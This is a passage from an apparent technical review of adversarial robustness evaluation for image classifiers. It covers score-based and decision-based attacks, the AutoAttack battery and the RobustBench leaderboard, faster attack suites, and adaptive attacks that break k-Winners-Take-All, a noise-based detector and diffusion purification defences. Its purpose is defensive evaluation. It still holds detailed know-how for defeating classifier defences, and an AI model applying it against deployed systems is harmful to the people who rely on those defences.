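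Uesato and colleagues used SPSA where gradients were missing or unhelpful and PGD elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, they reduced PixelDefend's accuracy under attack from 75% to below 10%, about the same as BPDA had. On ImageNet, at a budget of 2/255, they reduced the accuracy of random resizing and padding from 36% to below 1% and that of a denoising defence from 75% to 0%. They did not reduce the accuracy of adversarial training below the existing figure of 47%.

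### Labels only, or no access at all

Decision-based attacks need only the top label, which is all some systems return. The best known is the boundary attack, and the Brendel attack was modeled on it. Both start from a misclassified image and move along the boundary, but the boundary attack tries random steps and keeps those that bring the image closer to the original without restoring the correct label. HopSkipJumpAttack, a later version, estimates the direction of the boundary by checking which of many small random changes alter the label.

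Decision-based attacks tend to need more queries than score-based attacks because a label shows only which side of the boundary a point is on, while a score also shows whether a change helped. However, decision-based attacks don't depend on scores or gradients being meaningful.

A transfer attack queries the target once per image, but the attacker first builds it against another network, and training that network can take a lot of compute, especially for ImageNet.

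| Attack | What the attacker observes | Cost per image | When a failure is informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary walk, FAB | Parameters and gradients | From tens of passes to thousands | If gradients at the boundary are usable |
| Square Attack | Class scores | Usually up to 10,000 queries | If the scores are honest and more queries no longer help |
| SPSA | Class scores | $2n$ queries per step | If the scores are honest and a larger $n$ no longer helps |
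| Decision-based | Top label | Usually more than score-based attacks | If the perturbation has stopped shrinking over repeated runs |
| Transfer | Another network | One query | Rarely |

Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether the evaluation would have found adversarial examples if they existed. A transfer attack often would not, however long it runs, because even a perfect adversarial example for one network may not fool another. They describe a defended model whose accuracy hardly changed under a transfer attack even though its true robust accuracy was 0%. A transfer attack that succeeds is still as conclusive as any other successful attack.

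Gradient-free attacks can also miss adversarial examples. On the same MNIST network at an L2 budget of 2.5, a score-based attack called SignHunter left 94.9% accuracy, while Square Attack left 2.4%. SignHunter changes every pixel by the same amount, so it searches only a small part of the L2 region. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a variant of Square Attack converges, but only to a point where the gradient vanishes, which need not be the worst point. The proof also assumes a smooth function and does not account for the limits of the allowed region.

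### A defence against query attacks

The defence in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) shows how a score-based attack can fail on a fragile network. It leaves the classifier unchanged and alters the probabilities returned. For each query, it computes how the logits depend on the input, then chooses new probabilities whose apparent margin decreases in a different direction from the true margin. The top label stays the same. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the absolute changes to the probabilities summed to 0.58 per image on average and 1.25 at most, out of a possible 2. The defence adds about 15% to the time for each prediction.

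This causes errors at step 4 of Square Attack, where the attack keeps or undoes a change according to the margin. For small random steps, the chance of a wrong decision is roughly the angle between the true and apparent gradients divided by 180°. In tests on ten ImageNet images, many of the angles were near 50°, which would make about 28% of decisions wrong. Small steps that follow the apparent gradient still reduce the true margin, but more slowly, because 50° is less than 90°.

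The main experiments allowed 1,000 queries per image. Adding the defence to an otherwise undefended CIFAR-10 network reduced Square Attack's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7% at a perturbation budget of 0.05. The successful attacks took 11 queries on average, so most of them must have succeeded with the initial stripes or the first few squares, while the unsuccessful attacks stalled. It is unclear how many would have succeeded with Square Attack's usual 10,000 queries. On an ImageNet vision transformer, the defence reduced the success rate from 97.9% to 33.8%, but an older defence that also manipulates scores reduced it to 26.7%.

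None of this makes the classifier more robust. Every image that fooled it before still does, because the defence never changes the top label. A decision-based attacker receives the same answers as without the defence, and a white-box attacker can ignore the altered probabilities and use the original logits. An evaluator with access to the network should run Square Attack on the original logits too.

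## Running a standard battery of attacks

Since no single attack is the strongest on every network, an evaluator should run several and count an image as a failure if any of them succeeds. Developers who choose and tune the attacks on their own defence can easily pick weak ones, even without meaning to. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, removes most of that choice by running four attacks with fixed settings. The evaluator supplies only the network, the images, the norm and the perturbation budget.

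### The four attacks and their cost

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, then Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, then a targeted version of FAB, and finally Square Attack. The targeted attacks try the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the clean image. Each run of a gradient attack uses 100 iterations, and Square Attack can make up to 5,000 queries. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks finds an adversarial example within the perturbation budget.

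An image that survives goes through every attack in full. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, counted the passes through the network that this takes:

| Attack | Runs | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 1 of 100 iterations | 100 | 100 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 9 of 100 iterations | 900 | 900 |
| FAB, targeted | 9 of 100 iterations | 1,827 | 900 |
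| Square Attack | 1 of 5,000 queries | 5,000 | 0 |
| Total | | 7,827 | 1,900 |

The battery takes 9,727 passes for each image that survives every attack, and over half of them are for Square Attack. PGD with 20 steps takes 40 passes per image. If all 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set survived, the battery would need about 97 million passes.

Real evaluations need fewer, because each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Croce and Hein explain in *AutoAttack*, the code's documentation, that the standard evaluation runs the attacks one after another on each batch. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues give a sample run with two attacks in *RobustBench*, the documentation for the leaderboard's software. The network classified 46 of 50 images correctly. The first attack broke 19 of those 46, and the second broke one of the remaining 27. That left 26 of 50,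 a robust accuracy of 52%.

This saves more computation when the network is fragile. Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More?*, ran the battery on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images against a robust network from the leaderboard, and 67.8% of the images survived. The battery used an average of 6,683 passes per image, 31% fewer than for an image that survives every attack. For the fragile network by Wang and Zhang in the next table, the accuracies imply at most 37 million passes for the whole test set, compared with 90 million for running every attack on all 9,282 images that the network classifies correctly.

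An evaluator can also run every attack on the full test set. This takes longer, but it shows how strong each attack is on its own, which can reveal a problem with the gradients.

### What each attack contributes

Croce and Hein wanted attacks that fail in different places. These five networks from their study show why, with every figure a robust accuracy in per cent:

| Defence | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB, targeted | Square Attack | All four | Claimed |
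|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 | 62.5 |
| Wang and Zhang | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 | 66.9 |
| Chan and colleagues | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 | 89.62 |

Wang and Zhang claimed 66.9% robust accuracy for their CIFAR-10 network, but two of the four attacks in the battery each reduced it to below 30%. The other two attacks failed, with Auto-PGD on cross-entropy leaving 69.62% and Square Attack leaving 66.77%. An evaluator who ran only those two could have taken their agreement as confirmation of the claim, since the two attacks have almost nothing in common.

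The combined figure is also lower than the best single attack's. FAB left 2,910 of the 10,000 test images correctly classified and the full battery left 2,693, so the other attacks broke 217 images that FAB had not. For the Carmon network, the rest of the battery broke only one image that targeted Auto-PGD had missed.

Three of the four attacks failed badly on at least one network. Croce and Hein measured how far each attack fell short of the best one. At worst, the gap was 89 points for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB. Targeted Auto-PGD was always within 12 points of the best, so it is the safest choice for an evaluator who can run only one attack. On MNIST, however, Square Attack was usually the strongest.

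### The 2020 study

Croce and Hein ran the battery on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers, 43 of them trained for L-infinity robustness and six for L2. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had claimed. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The robust accuracy of one MNIST defence fell from a claimed 64.25% to zero.

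In the one exception, the developers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.81%, and AutoAttack gave 52.84%. They had used a version of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

Much of the apparent progress since 2017 disappeared. The standard adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues kept 44.04% accuracy. Zhang and Xu had claimed 68.7% for adversarial interpolation training, but their network kept 36.45%. The defences that improved on standard adversarial training were mostly variants of it. The two best, by Carmon and colleagues and by Alayrac and colleagues, used additional training data.

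Small differences between claimed and measured accuracy in this study mean little, because some developers had tested on only part of the test set and Croce and Hein had to retrain a few networks. Neither problem could explain a drop of 30 points. The study may also have missed some of the weaker defences, because several developers did not reply or could not supply a network.

### The version for randomised defences

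Croce and Hein changed the battery for defences that make random choices. Auto-PGD uses the untargeted losses and applies EOT by averaging 20 gradients at every step. Square Attack keeps a change only if it lowers the average loss over 20 passes, and stops after 1,000 iterations. They left FAB out because it returns points on or very near the decision boundary, where a small random change in the classifier can restore the correct label.

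They then classified each adversarial example five times and reported the average accuracy. Across nine evaluations of defences from three papers, this average was always lower than the claimed accuracy, by more than 10 percentage points in seven cases and more than 25 in three. Yang and colleagues had claimed 52.8% accuracy for one network, but the attacks reduced it to 26.3%.

Only three of the nine evaluations tested the averaging, though. The other six covered a family of classifiers by Grathwohl and colleagues in which the randomness had little influence. For these, Croce and Hein attacked the least random version without averaging and reused the resulting adversarial examples on the others.

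According to the documentation, the released version for randomised defences runs only the two Auto-PGD attacks. With 20 gradients per step, they take 8,000 passes for an image that survives both, slightly fewer than the standard battery. This version has no gradient-free attack, so a randomised defence that also masks its gradients could pass it. An evaluator should add Square Attack with averaging, as the original study did.

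### RobustBench

Croce and Hein first kept their own list of results, which RobustBench has since replaced. The RobustBench website lists more than 120 models and offers over 80 of them for download. Its tables give these leaders for L-infinity robustness:

| Dataset and budget | Leading network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, by Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
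| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16, by Wang and colleagues | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L, trained with a method called MIMIR | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The best figure on CIFAR-10 has risen by 14 points since the 2020 study, and the Carmon network, which ranked first in that study, is now 35th.

The leaderboard seems to have slowed. None of the entries in these tables is newer than 2024, and in August 2025 Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded that nobody had changed the code since March. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed the Bartoldson network first. Someone may have built a more robust network without submitting it.

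Small gaps on ImageNet should not count for much either. The second-ranked network, another Swin-L, has 59.56%, which is 0.12 points behind the first. That is a difference of six images if the test uses 5,000, the number in RobustBench's example command. Melamed and colleagues measured 59.90% for the second network and attribute such differences to newer software libraries. Xie and colleagues measured 57.26% for what appears to be the same network, but that gap probably has another cause, such as different images or preprocessing.

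RobustBench does not admit every defence. Croce and colleagues require three things of a network:

- its gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero;
- it makes no random choices when it classifies an image;
- it runs no optimisation loop when it classifies an image.

These rules exclude the three causes of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues identified. Croce and colleagues argue that defences of these kinds mostly just make gradient attacks harder, unless they come with a proof of robustness. They expect a fixed battery to measure robustness accurately for most of the remaining networks.

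Developers run the evaluation on their own network and submit the result. Anyone may also submit a stronger attack on a listed network, and the leaderboard then shows the lowest known accuracy. For example, it lists one network by Gowal and colleagues at 65.87%, the figure from its developers' evaluation, because AutoAttack gave a slightly higher accuracy of 65.88%.

### What the battery can miss

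Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as the minimal test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack. A defence that passes still needs to be tested with an attack designed for it. Much of the criticism of AutoAttack applies to people who stop evaluating once a defence passes.

Because the code is public and the settings never change, developers can overfit a defence to the battery, even unintentionally. Trying 20 variants of a defence and keeping the one with the highest AutoAttack accuracy favours variants on which the battery happens to be weak. RobustBench acknowledges this danger and asks for outside evaluations with adaptive attacks, especially when AutoAttack warns that its estimate may be too high. Since September 2021, AutoAttack's code has included automatic checks for defences unsuited to the battery.

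AutoAttack seems to miss very little on ordinary adversarially trained networks. Xie and colleagues attacked ten leading CIFAR-10 networks with a sequence of 17 attacks. On nine of them, accuracy under these attacks was at most 0.18 percentage points lower than under AutoAttack. On the tenth, a system that mixes the outputs of two networks, accuracy was 67.07% under the 17 attacks and 68.06% under AutoAttack. This system is the least conventional of the ten, so AutoAttack may well miss more on unusual defences.

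The results for k-Winners-Take-All support this. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 18.50%, with Square Attack causing most of the drop. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts instead of 5,000 queries and one run, it reduced accuracy to 8.0% on 500 images. The fixed settings had therefore overestimated the network's robustness roughly twofold, but they were enough to show that the claimed 52.4% was far too high.

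AutoAttack also tests one norm at a time. *Auto-ART* notes that published work disagrees about how reliable fixed batteries are, because new types of attack can reverse leaderboard rankings. It cites a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths. Worst-case accuracy across all of these attacks was below random guessing. The models' leaderboard figures can still be correct, because the developers claimed robustness in only one norm at one budget, but those figures don't show how the models perform outside that setting.

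*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of many image classifiers, objects that the battery is too strong. It reduced nearly all networks without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy, so the paper used FGSM and PGD to tell them apart. However, near-zero accuracy is correct for those networks at the usual budgets. If a weaker attack fails on some of them, its results partly reflect how hard each network is to attack, not only how robust it is. Ranking them by accuracy at a smaller budget, or by the median smallest perturbation, would avoid that problem. The paper also cites Lorenz and colleagues, who found that AutoAttack's perturbations are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. Detectability matters if the defence includes a detector, but the battery's threat model does not cover such defences.

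The last common complaint is that running half of the battery is often a waste. Melis and colleagues recorded the share of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images broken after each stage and the running time. The columns show results for a robust convolutional network, a robust vision transformer and a network that relies on obfuscated gradients.

| Attacks run so far | Convolutional | Transformer | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
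| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 28.6% (74 s) | 40.3% (213 s) | 64.3% (22 s) |
| and Auto-PGD, targeted | 32.2% (556 s) | 41.8% (1,392 s) | 75.6% (193 s) |
| and FAB | 32.2% (1,258 s) | 41.9% (3,110 s) | 75.6% (359 s) |
| and Square Attack | 32.2% (2,449 s) | 41.9% (6,046 s) | 86.5% (672 s) |

On the two robust networks, FAB and Square Attack took about 77% of the time and broke at most one more image. On the third network, Square Attack broke another 109. Melis and colleagues conclude that the first two attacks are enough for networks without obfuscated gradients. But an evaluator does not know beforehand whether a new defence has obfuscated gradients, and if Square Attack finds nothing, that is useful evidence that it does not. The case for FAB is weaker, because it added nothing on the obfuscated network either, and its best results in the 2020 study were on a few unusual defences such as Wang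 and Zhang's.

### Faster batteries

The times in the table are for 1,000 images on one graphics processor. At the same rate, the full CIFAR-10 test set would take nearly 7 hours for the convolutional network and 17 for the transformer. Xie and colleagues note that AutoAttack often takes longer than training the network. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), whose defence combines many versions of an image, reports that evaluating 1,024 images took several hours on an A100, a powerful data-centre processor. For quick checks, the paper used 128 images and the first two attacks.

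Other researchers also shorten the final evaluation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* uses fewer images and steps, and runs only the Auto-PGD attacks and Square Attack. The paper argues that attacks on fragile images usually succeed within a few steps and that more steps rarely help on the others. That is reasonable for adversarially trained networks, but bad gradients can also slow an attack, so the shortcut is risky for an unfamiliar defence.

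A better approach is to choose the target classes more carefully. On ImageNet, AutoAttack tries only the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, out of 999, and these are not always the easiest to reach. MALT, an attack by Melamed and colleagues, scores each class by the ratio that FAB uses to estimate the distance to a decision boundary. The numerator is the gap between the correct class's logit and that class's logit, and the denominator is how quickly the attack can close the gap. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 10. A class with a logit of 8 has a gap of 2, so with a denominator of 1 its estimated distance is 2. A class with a logit of 4 has a gap of 6, but with a denominator of 6 its estimated distance is only 1. AutoAttack would try the first class before the second, although the second is probably easier to reach.

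MALT computes this score once, at the clean image, for the 100 classes with the highest logits. It then runs targeted Auto-PGD on the nine with the best scores. An image that survives takes 1,900 passes, about a fifth of AutoAttack's total. On nine CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks, MALT broke every image that AutoAttack broke and sometimes a few more. For one ImageNet image, the target class that worked had only the 52nd highest logit. MALT cannot find new targets on CIFAR-10 because AutoAttack already tries all nine wrong classes there.

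Xie and colleagues kept the choice of targets and looked for a stronger single attack. Their probability margin attack, PMA, combines the probability margin loss with margin decomposition. It took 3% of AutoAttack's time on their 29 networks and came within 0.4 points of its accuracy on all of them. This speed let them evaluate ImageNet networks on a million images. For ordinary evaluations, they recommend PMA+, which adds targeted Auto-PGD. It takes a quarter of AutoAttack's time and gave slightly lower accuracy than AutoAttack on every network.

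In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) tried to do without target classes. Their simplest variant uses cross-entropy for the initial gradient of Auto-PGD and untargeted DLR for the rest. On one CIFAR-10 network, this change lowered the measured accuracy from 68.23% to 67.67%. The improved variant begins with a few steps that push the image away from whichever class currently ranks tenth. It lowered accuracy to 67.44% in 275 seconds, compared with 67.29% in 1,938 seconds for targeted Auto-PGD.

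The table compares these options. A negative change means a lower measured accuracy, and therefore a stronger attack.

| Faster option | Compared with | Share of the time | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two attacks only (Melis and colleagues) | AutoAttack | 23% to 29% | 0 to +0.1 on robust networks, +10.9 on the obfuscated one |
| MALT | AutoAttack | 19% to 30% | −0.07 to 0 |
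| PMA | AutoAttack | 3% | −0.03 to +0.37 |
| PMA+ | AutoAttack | 25% | −0.15 to −0.02 |
| Improved untargeted Auto-PGD, one run | Targeted Auto-PGD | 12% to 20% | +0.01 to +0.70 |

*Auto-ART* screens networks without attacking them. It uses an index by Song and colleagues that measures how well a network separates the classes in its internal features. Computing the index takes about a thirtieth of the time of PGD. Its rankings had a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81 with AutoAttack's, so the two rankings differed in the order of at most about one in ten pairs of networks. The index does not measure robust accuracy, and Song and colleagues validated it only on convolutional networks. It could help decide which networks to evaluate first, but it cannot support a claim of robustness.

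None of these faster options includes Square Attack, and their developers tested them almost entirely on adversarially trained networks with usable gradients. Running Square Attack in full would add about half of AutoAttack's running time. A faster safeguard is to run it first on a random sample of the images that survive the fast attack. On the obfuscated network that Melis and colleagues tested, Square Attack broke 45% of the images that had survived the other three attacks, so a sample of 20 survivors would almost certainly have revealed the problem. If it breaks more than one or two images in a sample of 100, the evaluator should run it on all the survivors and look for the cause of the masking.

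## Designing an attack for a particular defence

An evaluator designs an adaptive attack for the defence under test, using full knowledge of how it works, whereas a fixed battery of attacks treats every network alike. Tramèr and colleagues report that almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. All thirteen defences they examined still failed. They blame the way researchers designed the attacks, because many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without asking what the new defence changed. Their own stronger attacks used only well-known tools.

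They picked thirteen defences from three leading machine learning conferences because each illustrated a different idea. They reported on all thirteen, not only the ones they broke, but the thirteen are not a random sample of defences. The developers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the developers of the other did not reply.

### Reading the defence and forming hypotheses

Tramèr and colleagues first read the paper describing a defence for reasons it might fail despite the reported tests. They then read the source code, which can contain details the paper leaves out. For instance, one defence based on error-correcting codes passed its outputs through $\log(\exp(y))$. In exact arithmetic this changes nothing, but on a computer it makes the gradients unstable. Once they removed this operation, their attack broke the defence.

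A useful hypothesis predicts that a particular change will make the attack stronger, so the evaluator can test it. A classifier by Li, Bradshaw and Sharma combines three networks, several random draws per class and four scores, and has a detector that rejects inputs with unusual class probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues guessed that some of the four scores mattered more than others, so attacking one might be enough. They also guessed that an image that fooled the classifier would need only small adjustments to pass the detector.

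Their first experiments, with more PGD steps and more random draws, had little effect. Then they tried random perturbations with many restarts, and after a few thousand trials the accuracy of the MNIST version fell below 50%. It fell because the defence's estimates of its own scores varied so much from run to run that enough attempts would eventually produce an error, and not because noise confused the network, which was the obvious explanation. An evaluator who recorded only the lower accuracy would have missed this.

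After the first experiments, the evaluator writes a loss, chooses a method to optimise it, and revises both as results come in. Tramèr and colleagues stay as close as they can to plain gradient descent and add complexity only when something simpler fails, because it is easier to work out why a simple attack failed. If the whole defence is differentiable, they attack all of it. If it has many parts, they look for the one or two that its robustness depends on.

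### Consistent losses

A loss is consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. The highest point in the allowed region is then a successful attack whenever one exists. With an inconsistent loss, even a perfect optimiser can end at a point where the attack fails, so more steps and restarts do not help. Saturation is a different problem, in which the gradient vanishes even though the loss may peak in the right place. Tramèr and colleagues list inconsistent losses as a theme in five of their thirteen case studies.

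Cross-entropy is already slightly inconsistent for an ordinary classifier, because its value can be higher on a correctly classified image than on a misclassified one. The problem gets much worse when a defence can reject inputs. Suppose a detector rejects any input with a score $d$ above 1, and let $m$ be the classifier's margin. The attacker can reach two perturbed versions of an image:

| Input | Margin $m$ | Detector score $d$ | Result |
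|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 2 | 0 | Correct |
| Version A | −8 | 3 | Wrong, but rejected |
| Version B | −0.5 | 0.5 | Wrong and accepted |

An attack that maximises $-m$ prefers A, which fails. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty and maximise $-m-\lambda d$. With $\lambda=1$ the attack still prefers A, and with $\lambda=10$ it prefers the clean image. Only a weight between 3 and 5 leads to B, and the right range would be different for another image. The loss

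$$\min(-m,\;1-d)$$

has no weight to tune. It equals −2 for the clean image, −2 for A and 0.5 for B, and it is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong and the detector accepts the input. It can still be hard to optimise, because at any point its gradient comes from only one of the two terms.

### k-Winners-Take-All

The main difficulty in attacking k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) was the optimisation. Each layer keeps its $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. If $k=1$ and a layer computes $(3.00,\,2.99,\,0.50)$, it outputs $(3.00,\,0,\,0)$. A tiny change to the image could turn the activations into $(2.99,\,3.00,\,0.50)$, and the output would jump to $(0,\,3.00,\,0)$.

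*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019) describes a defence designed to destroy the gradients that white-box attacks need. It also explains why the jumps in the network's output don't prevent training. A weight update changes the set of winning activations for only a few training images, so the jumps have little effect on the total loss. An attacker works on one image at a time, so the jumps aren't averaged out.

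Their strongest results came from layers that kept 10% of activations. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with these layers, the lowest accuracy under any of their attacks was 50.7%, compared with 43.6% for the same architecture with ordinary activations. Tramèr and colleagues give the claimed accuracy as 50.0%.

Tramèr and colleagues found several weaknesses in this evaluation. The attacks took only 20 to 40 steps and had no restarts, and two of them minimised the L2 norm although the claim was about L-infinity. Most seriously, the only black-box tests were transfer attacks. The developers had assumed that if gradient attacks failed, attacks without gradients would do no better. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less.

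They first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss jumped up and down without a clear trend, and adversarial examples seemed to turn up by chance. They then plotted the margin along a random direction from a clean image. The margin stayed nearly flat, jumped to a new level and stayed flat again, all within a perturbation of 0.1%. A gradient gives the slope of one plateau but no information about the jumps, which determine whether the attack succeeds.

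The solution was to follow the average trend of the loss over a wider area. For random perturbations $\delta_j$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, one standard estimate of that trend is

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{M\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\big[L(x+\delta_j)-L(x-\delta_j)\big]\,\delta_j.$$

This is much like SPSA, except that the perturbations follow a normal distribution. Tramèr and colleagues used $M=20{,}000$ perturbations per step, with $\sigma$ equal to the whole budget of 8/255.

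Their printed formula instead averages the network's exact gradients at the perturbed points. The surrounding text describes a black-box attack based on differences in the loss, and *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) also identifies the attack as NES, a method of that type. This matters because an average of 20,000 exact gradients still contains no information about the jumps, whereas differences in the loss can span them, as SPSA's did with rounded pixels.

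After 100 steps, the adversarially trained network had 0.16% accuracy. A version without adversarial training, for which the developers had claimed 13.1%, fell to 0%. The attack needs about two million queries per image. k-WTA also seems to have made adversarial training worse, since the same architecture with ordinary activations had kept over 40% accuracy under the developers' attacks. This is probably because the attack used during training seldom found strong adversarial examples, so the network did not learn to resist them.

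Croce and Hein measured 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, against a claimed 52.4%, but evidently on a different network, because the claimed accuracies differ at almost the same budget. The drop from 18.50% to 0.16% therefore does not show how much the tailored attack added. A fairer comparison is with the 5.40% that Yao and colleagues measured under AutoAttack on the network that NES had reduced to 0.16%. AutoAttack was enough to refute the claim for that network, and the tailored attack removed most of the remaining accuracy.

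### The Odds are Odd

The defence in *The Odds are Odd*, by Roth and colleagues, tries to detect adversarial examples. It assumes that random noise changes a network's output more on an adversarial example than on a clean image. Let $y$ be the class the network predicts and $i$ any other class. The detector computes

$$T_i(x)=\big[z_y(x)-z_i(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[z_y(x+\delta)-z_i(x+\delta)\big],$$

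which is the lead of the predicted class minus its average lead once noise is added. It rejects the input if $T_i$ exceeds a threshold for any class.

Tramèr and colleagues looked at the two parts separately and saw why existing attacks fail. The numbers below, which assume a threshold of 2, are made up to illustrate their analysis.

| Input | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | $T_i$ |
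|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| PGD example | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Carlini-Wagner example | 0.1 | −3 | 3.1 |
| PGD example with EOT | 30 | 25 | 5 |

PGD keeps raising the loss after the network has misclassified the input, which gives the wrong class an abnormally large lead. The Carlini-Wagner attack stops just across the decision boundary, where noise easily restores the correct label. Roth and colleagues also tried PGD with EOT, which makes the example more resistant to noise but still pushes the network towards extreme confidence. All three attacks fool the classifier, but they produce examples that the detector can recognise.

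A successful example needs an ordinary lead that also survives noise. Tramèr and colleagues therefore chose a clean image $x_t$ from another class and used PGD to minimise

$$\|z(x')-z(x_t)\|_2^2.$$

This is called logit matching. If the distance reaches zero, the network gives the same output for the perturbed image as for a clean image of the wrong class.

Roth and colleagues had claimed that their detector caught 71.4% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Logit matching fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the examples. A more elaborate version with ten kinds of noise caught 10%. It applies more tests to each input, so it needs looser thresholds to avoid rejecting too many clean images.

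The detector still caught some adversarial examples because the loss matched the logits only without noise. Tramèr and colleagues then applied EOT to logit matching, so that the logits also had to match on average when noise was added. The detection rate fell to 0%, below the rate at which the detector rejects clean images. Roth and colleagues had also used EOT, but it was not enough because they averaged the gradients of an unsuitable loss.

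Logit matching would probably work less well if the detector protected an adversarially trained network. Earlier research found that small perturbations rarely make such a network's logits match those it produces for an image from another class. Tramèr and colleagues leave open how well the detector would work on such a network.

### Diffusion purification: the first claims

The best-known recent purification defences clean the image with a diffusion model, which removes noise in many small steps. DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, first mixes the input $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

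$$\tilde x=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon.$$

The diffusion model then removes the noise. The idea is that the noise drowns out the attacker's perturbation and the model restores a normal image. A lower $\alpha$ removes more of the perturbation but also more of the image's content.

On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack with EOT, more than 5 points above the best comparable network trained adversarially without extra data. Under BPDA with EOT, which researchers had used against earlier purification defences, accuracy was 81.40%.

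BPDA was weaker because the identity function approximates a diffusion model poorly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares several purifiers on clean images and finds that blurring and JPEG compression change the images little, whereas diffusion models change them substantially.

An attacker should therefore differentiate through the purification process. Standard software stores the intermediate results of every denoising step, which quickly takes up too much memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the process. This method needs little memory, but its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

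### Better gradients for diffusion purification

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with a version of the purification that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, which an attacker can differentiate through directly. The gradient is only approximate, but DiffPure's accuracy under PGD with EOT fell from 74.38% to 46.84%. GDMP is a similar defence that also uses the original input to guide the denoising, and its accuracy fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%.

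They found the same pattern in two purifiers that do not use diffusion. DISCO's accuracy was 47.18% under BPDA and 0% under an attack that used direct gradients. SODEF's was 49.28%, lower than the 53.69% its classifier had without the defence.

The choice of attack also mattered. With Lee and Kim's gradients, DiffPure kept 63.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, nearly 17 points more than under PGD with EOT. *DiffAttack* (2023) added a loss at intermediate steps of the purification and reported 46.88%.

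Exact gradients are also possible with little memory. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, use a technique called checkpointing:

1. Run the purification and save only the image after each step and the random noise used in it.
2. Take the last step, recompute it from the saved image, and calculate its gradient.
3. Pass that gradient back to the step before, and continue to the first.

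The attacker computes every step twice but never needs the full working memory of more than one step.

Earlier researchers had tried checkpointing too, but Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found errors in the earlier code. Rounding could make the denoising network run at slightly different times in the forward and backward passes. Some programs did not reuse the forward pass's random noise on the backward pass, which matters for defences whose guidance depends on that noise. Others left out the gradient through the guidance. One program implemented Lee and Kim's approximation incorrectly. Evaluators had also used too few EOT samples, which made the gradients noisy.

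The most striking effect came from the missing guidance gradient in the evaluation of MimicDiffusion, a defence that starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker has to differentiate it, which standard software does not do by default. The original evaluation therefore had no meaningful gradient and reported 92.67% accuracy. After restoring the gradient, Kassis and colleagues measured 25.78% accuracy when the defence took a majority vote over 128 purifications.

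### Counting failures when purification is random

As with any random defence, DiffPure's measured accuracy also depends on how errors are counted. Most early evaluations purified the final adversarial image once. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that this understates the risk from an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly. Kassis and colleagues report results under both a strict rule, where the attack succeeds if any of ten purifications leads to an error, and a majority vote over ten. If each purification of an image has a 10% chance of leading to an error, the attack succeeds 65% of the time under the strict rule and almost never under the majority vote.

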